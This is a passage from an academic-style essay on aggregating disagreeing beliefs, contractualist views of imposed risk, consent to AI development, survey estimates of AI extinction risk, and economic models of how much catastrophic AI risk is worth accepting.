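Each side's expected gain is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6, so both want the canal, and the ex ante Pareto principle requires the evaluator to dig it. But the total gain is −2 whichever way the rock lies, so dominance requires a utilitarian evaluator not to dig. She could satisfy both principles if people agreed on the probabilities.

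Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity in a paper he wrote in 1997 and published much later (Mongin (2015), *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*). In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. Some hope it will end their old way of life, while others expect it to bring a little convenience and leave that way of life intact. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling it off at 0 and dying at −5, so each wants to fight only if he is more than 83% sure of winning.

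Mongin argues that an evaluator needs a reason to rank one option above another, and that people's preferences don't provide one by themselves. The reasons behind those preferences might provide one, but here they contradict each other. This doesn't mean she should oppose the bridge. Gilboa and his co-authors likewise say only that the duellists' agreement can't justify the duel.

This objection is narrower than Fleurbaey's argument for informed preferences, because it applies only when people's probabilities differ. At least one side of the town must be badly wrong about the rock. If both sides used the same probability, they could never both expect to gain, because the east would support the canal only if the chance that the rock favoured the east was above about 55%, and the west only if that chance was below about 45%.

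Even a small disagreement about probabilities can create spurious unanimity. Suppose one official puts the chance of a flood at 30% and another puts it at 20%, and a spinner has a one in three chance of landing on red. The first gives "a flood or red" a probability of about 53%, and the second about 47%. Suppose also that the officials want opposite things, and that a wager gives the first official his way if there is a flood or red, and the second his way otherwise. Both will prefer this wager to the reverse one, because each thinks it makes him more likely to get his way. Mongin proves that such cases always exist in Savage's theory when two people have different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways.

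### Why tastes and beliefs can't simply be combined

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities. Mongin showed in 1995 that it fails without this assumption. Suppose two people and the evaluator each maximise expected utility using their own probabilities, the evaluator obeys the Pareto principle, and the two people rank at least one pair of prospects the same way. Then, if the two people have different utility functions, they must have the same probabilities.

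The canal example shows why. The Pareto principle makes the evaluator add up the two sides' expected utilities, each calculated with that side's own probabilities. Suppose she gives the two sides equal weight. If the rock favours the east, to which the east gives a probability of 0.8 and the west 0.2, utility for the east counts four times as much as utility for the west. If the rock favours the west, it counts a quarter as much. But an evaluator with a single utility function has to trade off the two sides at the same rate in both cases, which she could do only by ignoring one side.

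According to Mongin and Pivato, allowing the evaluator to depart from expected utility theory doesn't help as long as she obeys dominance. She could weight each side differently in different states, but then we could no longer infer a definite probability from her choices. It would also be strange to care more about the east side in one state just because its residents had expected that state.

Perhaps people's beliefs are less precise than this. The economist Eric Danan and his co-authors let each person have a range of plausible probabilities, and prefer one option to another only if it is at least as good under every probability in that range. The evaluator can then obey the Pareto principle and count everybody, provided that all their ranges share at least one probability. This solves the canal problem because, at a shared probability, the two sides' expected gains must add up to −2,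 so they can't both expect to gain under every probability they find plausible.

But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, shows that this solution is fragile. If people find some probabilities in their range more plausible than others, the evaluator must ignore somebody unless they all share a most plausible probability. The evaluator would have to ignore one of two experts even if their ranges were almost the same and their best estimates were 10% and 10.1%. It is hard to believe that such a small difference could justify this, so the result looks more like a reason to weaken the Pareto principle.

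### Respecting agreement only when beliefs agree

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler would apply the principle only to options for which everyone agrees on the probability of each outcome. If all residents are indifferent between two such options, the evaluator must be indifferent too. They prove that she satisfies this condition if and only if her utility function is a weighted sum of people's utility functions and her probabilities are a weighted sum of people's probabilities.

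It is surprising that a condition about agreed probabilities determines what she should believe when people disagree. The proof begins with an event that everyone gives a probability of one half. Everyone is then indifferent between a bet on the event and the same bet against it. The evaluator must be indifferent as well, so she must also give the event one half. Gilboa and his co-authors show that she can match people in every such case only if her probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs, with weights that add up to 1. (Ruling out negative weights takes a further condition.)

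The weights on people's interests can differ from the weights on their beliefs, so the evaluator could count everyone's interests equally while giving a geologist's probabilities more weight than a shopkeeper's. If she counts the two sides' interests equally in the canal case, she rejects the canal whatever probability she uses, so the weights on beliefs make no difference.

Averaging can discard information, which is a serious objection to it. Suppose there is a 49% chance that an alarm at a plant was caused by a faulty sensor, a 49% chance that it was faulty wiring and a 2% chance that it was a real leak. One engineer checks the sensor and rules it out. Another rules out the wiring. Each now thinks there is about a 4% chance of a leak, so the average is also about 4%. Both want to restart the plant, and because they agree on the chance of a leak, even the restricted principle requires the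 evaluator to restart it, although their combined findings rule out everything except a leak.

This example follows one by Mongin and Pivato. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation*, point out that an evaluator who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted principle can already identify this information. In this example, she can identify it because each engineer gives zero probability to the cause they have ruled out. The evaluator should therefore pool what people know before she counts their agreement. In a similar example of Mongin's, the problem disappears once people hear each other's probabilities, although he expects harder cases to take many rounds of sharing.

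The restricted principle may also seem too narrow. Suppose a different project would give both sides 10 if it works and −12 if it doesn't, and one side thinks it has a 60% chance of working while the other thinks 80%. Both favour the project, and their agreement doesn't seem spurious. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* applies to cases like this, because it requires only that some shared belief could justify everyone's preference, and any probability above about 55% does. An evaluator who averages the two beliefs would also favour the project.

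### When people withhold judgement

Some people will say they can't tell which option is better. The usual Pareto principle doesn't take them into account, but Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, think their indecision is informative. They consider a principle they call Pareto*: if nobody judges one option to be at least as good as another, the evaluator shouldn't either.

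This leads to another kind of spurious unanimity. In their example, a reform will give one politician 30 and the other −70, or the reverse, while the status quo gives both 0. Both politicians think the chance that the reform favours the first is somewhere between 20% and 80%. At 80%, the first expects to gain 10 from the reform, and at 20%, the second does. So neither can say that the status quo is at least as good, and under Pareto* the evaluator can't either, even though the reform's total is −40 whatever happens. Each politician is relying on a different end of the same range of beliefs.

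Kurata and Nakamura prove that, when people's tastes are diverse enough, Pareto* lets the evaluator give weight to more than one person only if those people all share a single precise probability. They therefore restrict Pareto* to cases where everyone ranks the relevant outcomes alike. The evaluator must then have a range of plausible probabilities, as each person does. However we pick one probability from each person's range, her range must include some weighted average of those we picked.

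Suppose a reform would give each of two politicians 30 if it succeeds and −70 if it fails, so it is worthwhile only if its chance of success is at least 70%. One politician puts the chance between 60% and 80%, and the other between 20% and 30%, so neither can say that the reform is at least as good as the status quo. The earlier rule of Danan and his co-authors would still let the evaluator adopt the single figure of 80% and approve the reform. The new condition would not, because her range must include some figure between 30% and 60%, which is too low to justify the reform.

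An evaluator who accepts both this condition and the matching restriction of the ordinary Pareto principle must adopt any range that everybody shares, so she can't claim to be more certain than they are. The same rules cover people whose tastes differ slightly, as long as they would still agree if they swapped beliefs. The agreement about the canal doesn't meet this requirement, because the east would expect to lose 7.6 if it used the west's probabilities.

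*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, a companion paper by Kurata and Nakamura (2026), studies people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own tastes. Ana, for example, might not know whether illness is worth 0.7 or 0.8 to her. The unrestricted Pareto* principle is harmless in this case. For each combination of the utility functions people find plausible, the evaluator must keep a weighted sum of them. Vagueness about risk attitudes is therefore easier to combine than vagueness about probabilities.

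### Her own estimate, an average or the worst case

The evaluator can use her own probabilities, average other people's, or accept a range and act cautiously. Suppose a new plant would bring the town benefits she values as much as saving 20 lives. Its only danger is an accident that would kill all 10,000 residents. Half the engineers put the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000, half put it at 1 in 100, and the evaluator puts it at 1 in 1,000.

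| | Chance of an accident | Expected deaths | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own estimate | 1 in 1,000 | 10 | Build |
| Equal-weight average | About 1 in 200 | 50.5 | Don't build |
| Worst case in the range | 1 in 100 | 100 | Don't build |

*She could use her own estimate.* This lets her use what she knows about the quality of each forecast. If half the engineers relied on a faulty model, she can discount their figure. But she may be overconfident, and the residents can reasonably ask why her figure should decide whether they are exposed to the risk. She should at least revise her estimate in light of the engineers' estimates.

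Averaging the estimates counts every engineer's view, but high estimates dominate when the probabilities are small. If the more optimistic half lowered their figure to one in a million, the average would barely change. If 99 engineers said 1 in 10,000 and one said 1 in 2, the average would be about 1 in 200.

An evaluator with a range of probabilities often can't tell which option is better, but she still has to decide. As with unknown links between people's risks, she can judge each option by its lowest expected utility under any probability in the range. This makes most sense when nobody has good evidence, but the result then depends on which estimates she includes. The rule also doesn't always favour the new plant's opponents. If the town would otherwise keep an old plant that might have a 1 in 50 chance of the same accident, the worst case for refusing is 200 expected deaths, and under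 this rule she should build the new plant. If she has already counted people's risk aversion in their utilities, using the worst estimate adds further caution.

When a policymaker has good evidence about how likely the catastrophe is, it seems best for her to hear everyone's reasons, revise her own estimate, and base the decision on that. She can then check whether her decision would change if she used other estimates in the range that informed people defend.

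### What AI researchers expect

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published its fourth survey in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and the analysis covers 1,580 of them. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less in such venues.

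The general question was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined this question with two variants, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

An evaluator who would accept an AI policy only if this chance were below 15% would approve it if she used the median estimate and reject it if she used the average. If she used the highest estimate and excluded none, her figure would be at least 25%. Many researchers have also read the same arguments, so their estimates aren't independent, and a large sample doesn't make the average as reliable as it would if each researcher had separate evidence.

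Other surveys cover different events or different people. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about harm by 2030. They gave more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as examples of a catastrophe. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard.

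| Who answered | What would happen | By when | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar loss of power | No deadline | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
| Expert panel, late 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Extinction or similar loss of power | No deadline | Mean 50.5% |

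The first two means are similar in size but measure very different things. The expert panel would count a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe, even though it would be far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition, such as 800 million deaths, produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030. The panel's figure also assumes no new safeguards, and it falls to about 12% with practical ones.

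The Harvard audience answered nearly the same question as the researchers, but its members had chosen to attend an event about AI risk. If the evaluator averaged the two groups' answers with equal weight, she would get about 34%, and much of that figure would reflect who came to the event.

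## Can a good total justify a danger that some people did not accept?

Even when everyone agrees about the odds, the people in danger can ask why other people's gains should count as a reason to expose them. Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, think we owe each of those people an answer. On their view, an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. People may object only to what a principle does to them personally, and they can't add their complaints together, so the strongest single complaint normally decides. Contractualists would therefore save one woman's life rather than spare any number of strangers a mild headache, whereas a utilitarian would spare the strangers if there were enough of them.

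Each person's complaint is simple to identify when we know whom each option will harm. It is less clear whether someone who faces a 1 in 1,000 risk of death has a complaint about dying or only about a small risk.

### Frick's vaccines

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, takes it to be a complaint about a small risk. In his version of the theory, ex ante contractualism, the strength of a person's complaint depends on her expected utility before anyone knows how things will turn out. His best-known cases concern a virus that will kill a million young children unless they all get a vaccine:

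- With vaccine 1, every child survives, but the virus permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, and one child's death makes no other more or less likely.
- Vaccine 3 keeps 999,000 children in full health but does nothing for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify from their genes.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) gives full health a utility of 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0.

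| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average expected utility | 8 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Lowest expected utility of any child | 8 | 9.99 | 0 |
| Lowest final utility of any child | 8 | 0 (almost certainly) | 0 |

Going by the first row, a utilitarian considers vaccines 2 and 3 equally good. Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. Each of the 1,000 doomed children loses 8 if we choose vaccine 3 over vaccine 1, while each of the others loses only 2 if we choose vaccine 1 instead. But nobody has an ex ante complaint if we choose vaccine 2 over vaccine 1, because every child's expected utility rises by 1.99.

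Frick supports this by imagining that we are choosing for one child, Clara. We would give her vaccine 2, because it is the better bet for her. Choosing for a million children is like making Clara's choice a million times, so we can tell each child, including those who will die, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. We could not say this to the children who would be certain to die under vaccine 3. This is the ex ante Pareto principle again, but Frick bases it on what we can justify to each child, not on the total.

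### A victim nobody can name

Scanlon originally judged principles by their final results, but he later changed his mind and credited a draft of Frick's article. Contractualists who still take this ex post view would choose vaccine 1. Vaccine 2 will almost certainly leave some children dead, and those children have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Not yet knowing who they are doesn't make their loss any smaller. Fleurbaey's case for informed preferences starts from a similar thought.

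*Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) discusses an example by the philosopher Sophia Reibetanz Moreau. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one mine, and one of them is certain to set it off. Only one villager can remove it, and she will catch pneumonia if she goes out. The injury would be ten times as bad as the pneumonia, but each labourer has only a 1% chance of suffering it. The villager's ex ante complaint is therefore ten times as strong as any labourer's, so she may refuse to remove the mine. If everyone knew which labourer would set it off, she would have to remove it.

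Rüger gives a starker case. A villain holds 26 hostages in separate boxes, one made of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. We must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, whose occupants will survive with scars that lower their utility from 10 to 9.5. If we know who is in the ordinary box, any contractualist will save that person. But if nobody knows who is in which box, each hostage's expected utility is about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so an ex ante contractualist must let the person in the ordinary box die.

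An ex ante contractualist would now save the person in the ordinary box if there were fewer than 20 other hostages, but not if there were more. A utilitarian would do the same, which is awkward for contractualism because it is meant to stop many small harms from outweighing one death. Frick accepts this kind of result, which he describes in his subtitle as counting "the numbers without aggregating".

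He replies to the ex post view with Clara's case. If she were the only child to take vaccine 2 and she died, she would have no complaint about the choice. It would be odd if she had one just because other children had taken the same gamble. His reply is persuasive when the risks are independent, since what happens to the other children then makes no difference to Clara. It is less persuasive for the hostages, because the others escape their scars only if the person in the ordinary box dies.

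In *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, the philosopher Steuwer argues that we should discount a complaint about a harm when the harm is objectively uncertain, but not when we are merely ignorant of the outcome. Vaccine 2 might then be acceptable if its failures were truly random, but not if it was bound to fail in 1,000 particular children whom we could not identify. Rüger doubts that such objective chances exist. Even if they do, officials often won't be able to tell a random side effect from one caused by an undiscovered gene.

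Scanlon had a different worry about the ex ante view, which is that it might allow doctors to force painful experiments on a few people picked at random, because this could improve everyone's prospects. Frick answers that every step of a policy must be justifiable to each person when it is carried out, and nobody could justify the experiment to an unwilling subject. The same test explains common judgments about two cases from the philosopher Frances Kamm. Many people would let ambulances speed if this saved five patients for every pedestrian killed, but would reject a rule forbidding drivers to brake for a pedestrian in front of them.

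Suikkanen proposes a compromise in which people can complain, after the event, about both the harm they suffered and the risk they faced. With vaccine 1, each child has a paralysed leg and also faced a certainty of paralysis. A child's complaints about both could together outweigh the complaint of a child who died after facing a tiny risk. Suikkanen points out that we can match almost any verdict by adjusting how much the risks count. But then an official has to know the right verdict before she can set the weights.

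### When the odds are unequal from the start

Frick can't justify a policy to everyone as a good bet for them if some people could only lose. In one of his cases, a miner called Gareth is trapped underground. The money needed to rescue him could instead reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1% for each of 100 other miners, saving two lives on average. An ex ante contractualist would rescue Gareth, because he faces almost certain death otherwise, while his rescue would leave each of the others with only a small extra risk.

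She must do the same if there are a million other miners, although we can then expect 20,000 of them to die. Frick thinks this goes too far, and that we should also consider the effect on everyone's well-being. Rüger objects that an ex post contractualist could make the same exception, and that contractualism is of little use if we can appeal to the total whenever we dislike its verdict.

In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer (2025) discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path but never flies. He and ten million people like him each have a one in a million chance of serious injury from falling debris, so about ten of them will be hurt. An ex ante contractualist allows the flights, because a traveller would lose more by giving up flying than Jeb loses by bearing such a tiny risk. An ex post contractualist forbids them unless the victims receive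 enough compensation.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests telling Jeb that he, too, benefits from living in a society where people can pursue their own goals. That may be a fair answer to a 1 in a million risk, but it would sound unconvincing if the risk were 1 in 100.

In the town example, the total matters little on either view. Suppose a plant would raise the utility of 5,000 residents by 0.01 each, on a scale where death costs 1. If it exposes each of the other 5,000 to an independent 1 in 1,000 risk of death, the expected gain is 50 and the expected loss is 5. The ex ante contractualist would build the plant, but the ex post contractualist would not. If the plant instead exposes one person to a 1 in 50 risk, the expected loss is only 0.02, but the ex ante contractualist would refuse to build it because that person's complaint is twice as strong as anyone else's.

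The two views differ less when everyone shares the same fate. Endörfer counts a harm as foreseeable only if it is almost certain to happen to somebody, and allows that even an ex post contractualist might discount less likely harms. In the original town example, independent risks are almost certain to kill someone, while the shared accident is unlikely but could kill everybody. An ex post contractualist who discounts the accident because it is unlikely would therefore prefer the shared risk.

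### What compensation can do

Suppose that $500,000 would fully compensate Jeb for his injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each person hurt by debris, or pay all ten million people 50 cents in advance and nothing afterwards. Both schemes have an expected cost of $5 million and an expected value of 50 cents to each person. If people are neutral about risk, an ex ante contractualist has no reason to prefer paying only the injured, and should prefer paying everyone in advance if that payment rises to a dollar. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the dollar he already received was his compensation.

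Ex ante contractualists can reply that most people are risk averse and would prefer the insurance. Endörfer answers that a large enough advance payment, such as $10,000, would change their minds. But paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion, so the contractualists' reply seems good whenever the two schemes cost about the same.

For an ex post contractualist, compensation can make an otherwise forbidden activity permissible. If the payment leaves injured people no worse off than they would have been without the flights, they have no complaint about the injury. The people who pay must be able to afford it, and the conduct must not be objectionable in itself. For example, nobody may fire a revolver with five of its six chambers loaded at a stranger's legs, even if he pays for the damage.

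No payment can leave a dead person as well off as if she had lived, though money can make up for some of her family's losses. People can accept money in advance, as they do when they take dangerous jobs, and this may make it fair to expose them to the risk. But the payment compensates them for the danger, not for their deaths. Endörfer would therefore allow an activity that is sure to kill people only if banning it would lead to more deaths than allowing it, as banning speeding ambulances might. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

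### Asking everyone on earth

Frick's million children are too young to consent, but his view requires only that we could justify the choice to them. The mathematician Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, asks for more than this. He imagines that you are in a taxi with two members of your family when a bridge ahead begins to lift. You would refuse the driver's offer to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car.

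Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was about to decide whether to release the company's GPT-5 model. He points out three differences:

- We know the probability of a crash but have no reliable estimate of the risk from a new AI model.
- Far more is at stake with AI, both in the good it could do and in the eight billion lives that could be lost.
- The driver asks his passengers, whereas Altman has asked almost nobody.

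He thinks all three give Altman more reason for restraint. The third clearly does. The first does only if we should be cautious about unknown risks, since the true probability could also be lower than we fear. The second depends on how the benefits compare with the harms. For example, a 1% chance of death is too high a risk to take to save five minutes, but not to have an operation that cures a fatal disease.

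Häggström recognises that the medical rule of informed consent is hard to apply to a whole society. If everyone has a veto, almost nothing can go ahead. Even if each resident of the town had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all 10,000 would agree is about 1 in 22,000. But the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that we shouldn't call it informed consent if people can't opt out. Häggström therefore asks for "democratically legitimate collective consent", given by well-informed voters in elections where AI risk is a central issue. In a later post, *Full speed ahead!*, he says requiring everyone's consent would be "a bit much", but AI developers should at least have the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population" before building superintelligence.

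The post criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom for ignoring consent in a calculation that mostly favours building superintelligence early. But Bostrom points out that disease, ageing and other tragedies kill 170,000 people a day, and those people haven't consented to a delay. If anyone could veto a policy that worsened their chances of survival, a dying patient could veto waiting and a healthy person could veto going ahead. One could reply that delaying a technology doesn't kill the patient, while releasing a lethal one kills its victims. This is a good reason to wait by default, but not in every case, since we would blame officials who held back a safe vaccine.

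Ex ante contractualism gives little protection to people who did not accept a danger. Suppose a new technology would give one dying patient a 30% chance of a long life and expose everyone else to a 10% chance of death. If all their lives are equally valuable, the patient has the strongest complaint, as Gareth did, so the theory would allow risking everyone else's life for the sake of one person. A rule requiring majority consent would at least let the others refuse.

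However, a majority can be unfair to a minority. If 60% of the world's people agreed, more than three billion would not have. In the town, 51% of residents could vote to put a plant next to the other 49%. Voters can't shift a shared risk of extinction onto their neighbours, but some may expect cures and wealth while others expect to lose their jobs. Supporters may also agree for contradictory reasons, like the two sides of the town that both wanted the canal. A vote would be easier to defend if it came with limits on how bad anyone's prospects could become, and with compensation for losses that money can repair.

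People who haven't been born can't vote. Contractualists can take account of future people whom we might harm, such as those living near a power plant that will leak. They have a harder time condemning extinction on behalf of future people, because extinction would leave no future people to complain.

Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that we owe justification only to actual people. Suppose we must either shoot at someone with a revolver that has one of its six chambers loaded, or destroy a box that has a one in six chance of containing a person. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because there may be nobody inside to whom we owe a justification. By the same reasoning, people who will exist only if humanity survives would have a weaker claim than people alive today. Voters who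 care about future generations, as Häggström does, could still refuse the risk for the sake of those generations, but future people would then depend entirely on the goodwill of the living.

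## How much catastrophic risk from AI would one representative person accept?

Economists who ask whether the benefits of advanced AI could justify a risk of extinction usually treat society as one representative person. This person receives all the gains and dies if extinction occurs, so nobody bears the risk for someone else's benefit. The best-known such model is by Charles Jones of Stanford.

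### How long to run a dangerous technology

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that consumption per person grows by 10% a year while an AI is running, but that each year of running it also brings a 1% chance that everyone dies. Society chooses the number of years, T. To keep things simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then stay at their new level of consumption for ever. Expected utility is proportional to

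e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where δ is the yearly risk, g the growth rate and c₀ today's consumption. The first factor is the chance of survival.

Society should keep running the AI as long as another year's growth is worth more than another year's risk. Jones compares the two using the value of a year of life, which is about $250,000 in the United States. Average consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth roughly six years' consumption. A 1% yearly risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption. The growth adds 10%, so the AI is worth turning on. If the yearly risk is 2%, the equivalent loss is 12%, which is more than the growth adds, so society should never turn the AI on.

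As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop when

v(c) = g/δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that means stopping when v has risen from 6 to 10. How soon this happens depends on the utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or ū + log c if γ = 1

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how curved the utility function is. Death has a utility of 0, and Jones chooses the constant ū so that v is 6 today. If today's consumption is 1, utility is 6 + log c when γ is 1, and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2. Both equal 6 today, but as consumption grows, the first rises without limit while the second stays below 7.

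| γ | Years of running the AI | Consumption afterwards | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

With log utility, becoming 55 times richer raises a person's utility from 6 to 10. A two-thirds chance of 10 gives an expected utility of about 6.7, which is more than 6, so the person would accept the gamble. With γ at 2, becoming 55 times richer raises utility only to 6.98. A two-thirds chance of that gives about 4.7, so the person would refuse.

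Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up", and Stanford GSB Insights (2024) reports his warning that none of the results are predictions or prescriptions. His model does show that two people could agree about the growth and the danger, yet one could accept a 4% chance of extinction and the other a 33% chance.

### Longer lives

Jones's second model has a single decision to adopt AI or not. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With it, consumption grows faster, but there is a one-off chance that everyone dies immediately. The largest acceptable chance is

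δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with AI, if it goes well)

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

The second row is easy to check. Jones discounts the future at 2% a year, half of which is for mortality, so welfare is 325 without AI and about 342 with 10% growth. 325 is 4.9% less than 342, so the largest risk worth taking is 4.9%. Even infinite consumption starting tomorrow would raise welfare only to 350, because each year of life is already worth 6 and can't be worth more than 7.

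If AI also halves mortality, welfare rises to about 458. Growth can only improve years people would have lived anyway, but lower mortality adds years, each worth nearly 7. Jones describes these gains as "in the same units" as extinction. Both change how much life there is, so the limit on how much consumption can raise welfare doesn't apply.

However, Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality also makes the population grow faster. If births instead fell along with deaths, the population would stay on its old path. A planner who counted every year of life equally, whoever lived it, would then gain nothing from longer lives, and the acceptable risk would go back to 4.9%. The 29% figure applies to selfish people who want to live longer, or to a planner who welcomes a larger population.

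This matters even more when the planner gives more weight to the future. With infinite consumption, γ = 2 and a discount rate of 0.55%, Jones finds that the acceptable risk is 3.1% without the fall in mortality and 91% with it. The fall in mortality speeds up population growth, which almost cancels the discounting and makes the successful future very valuable. Jones argues that population growth isn't essential, and gives the example of a world with a constant number of births, where doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%. But the population still doubles in that example, and 50% is far below 91%.

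### Waiting, or paying for safety

In the first model, consumption stops growing once the AI is turned off. Houlden, in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, assumes that it grows by 2% a year instead. People then give up less by turning the AI off, and have more to lose if they die. With nearly logarithmic utility, this change cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2, 10% growth while the AI runs and a 1% yearly risk, turning the AI on is no longer worthwhile at any discount rate below 7%.

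Houlden also let society wait while researchers make the AI safer. A six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.9% or 0.95% raises welfare by up to 3.3% in some cases, but lowers it slightly in others because it delays the growth. Houlden then looked for the best length of pause and at first concluded that a pause was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and people either discounted the future little or had a low γ.

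In August 2025 Houlden added a correction, because the code had found the best choice only among similar ones and missed better choices further away. With the corrected code, pausing is best in more cases. For example, suppose γ is 2, the discount rate is 2%, the AI brings 30% growth, and the yearly risk falls by about 10% for each year of waiting. A choice between only "now" and "never" would miss the best option, which is to wait 20 years, until the yearly risk is about 0.14%. Waiting gives welfare of 332, compared with 329 for starting at once and 325 for never using the AI.

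Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI is coming anyway and asks what it is worth paying to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to the average person, which is more than a year's output per person. The amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys:

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of remaining life)

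where s is the share of income spent. Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of remaining life is about 180 years' consumption. If effectiveness is only 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend a little under 1.8% of its income.

In Jones's main example, the risk from AI is 1% over the next ten years. Safety work could remove at most half of that risk, and spending one year's GDP on safety work would remove a quarter of it. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model ten million times with randomly chosen parameter values. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year and was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs.

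None of this gives weight to future generations. If people care about just one future generation as large as their own, the best amount to spend in the main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. But in a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or the spending reduced it too little. With the main example's other assumptions, a risk of 0.1% would not be worth any spending.

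The weak point is the effectiveness of spending, since nobody knows how much a billion dollars would reduce the risk. Jones compares AI to Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, the economist Danial Lashkari objects that the deaths and the costs were much clearer with Covid-19. He suggests comparing AI with climate change, on which the United States spends roughly 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP. That is close to Jones's figure of 1%, though far below his averages.

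### A much stricter answer

"P(doom)" is an informal name for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) revise a model they first circulated in 2025. They imagine an AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people and takes over the main decisions in the economy. If its goals are compatible with human flourishing, consumption grows by perhaps 30% a year instead of 1.75%. If they aren't, everyone may die at once. The planner in the model discounts the future at 3%.

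| γ | Largest acceptable chance of immediate extinction |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | About 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner consider γ = 1.5 realistic. (Their table and discussion confirm the result of 0.28%, although one passage gives 0.0028%.) In their model, a planner with the same γ would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because discounting makes anything so distant almost worthless. She would never accept a risk that kept rising with the logarithm of consumption.

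The 0.28% figure is far below Jones's, even though the promised growth is three times as fast, mainly because the papers value life differently. Jones sets ū so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption. Growiec and Prettner instead measure consumption as a multiple of a subsistence minimum, and the numbers in their tables imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption when γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 when it is 2. Nobody behaves as if a year of life were worth that much. If we change their starting level of consumption so that a year of life is worth six years' consumption, and change nothing else, the acceptable risk when γ is 1.5 rises from 0.28% to about 16%. Their low figure is therefore due more to this choice of scale than to risk aversion.

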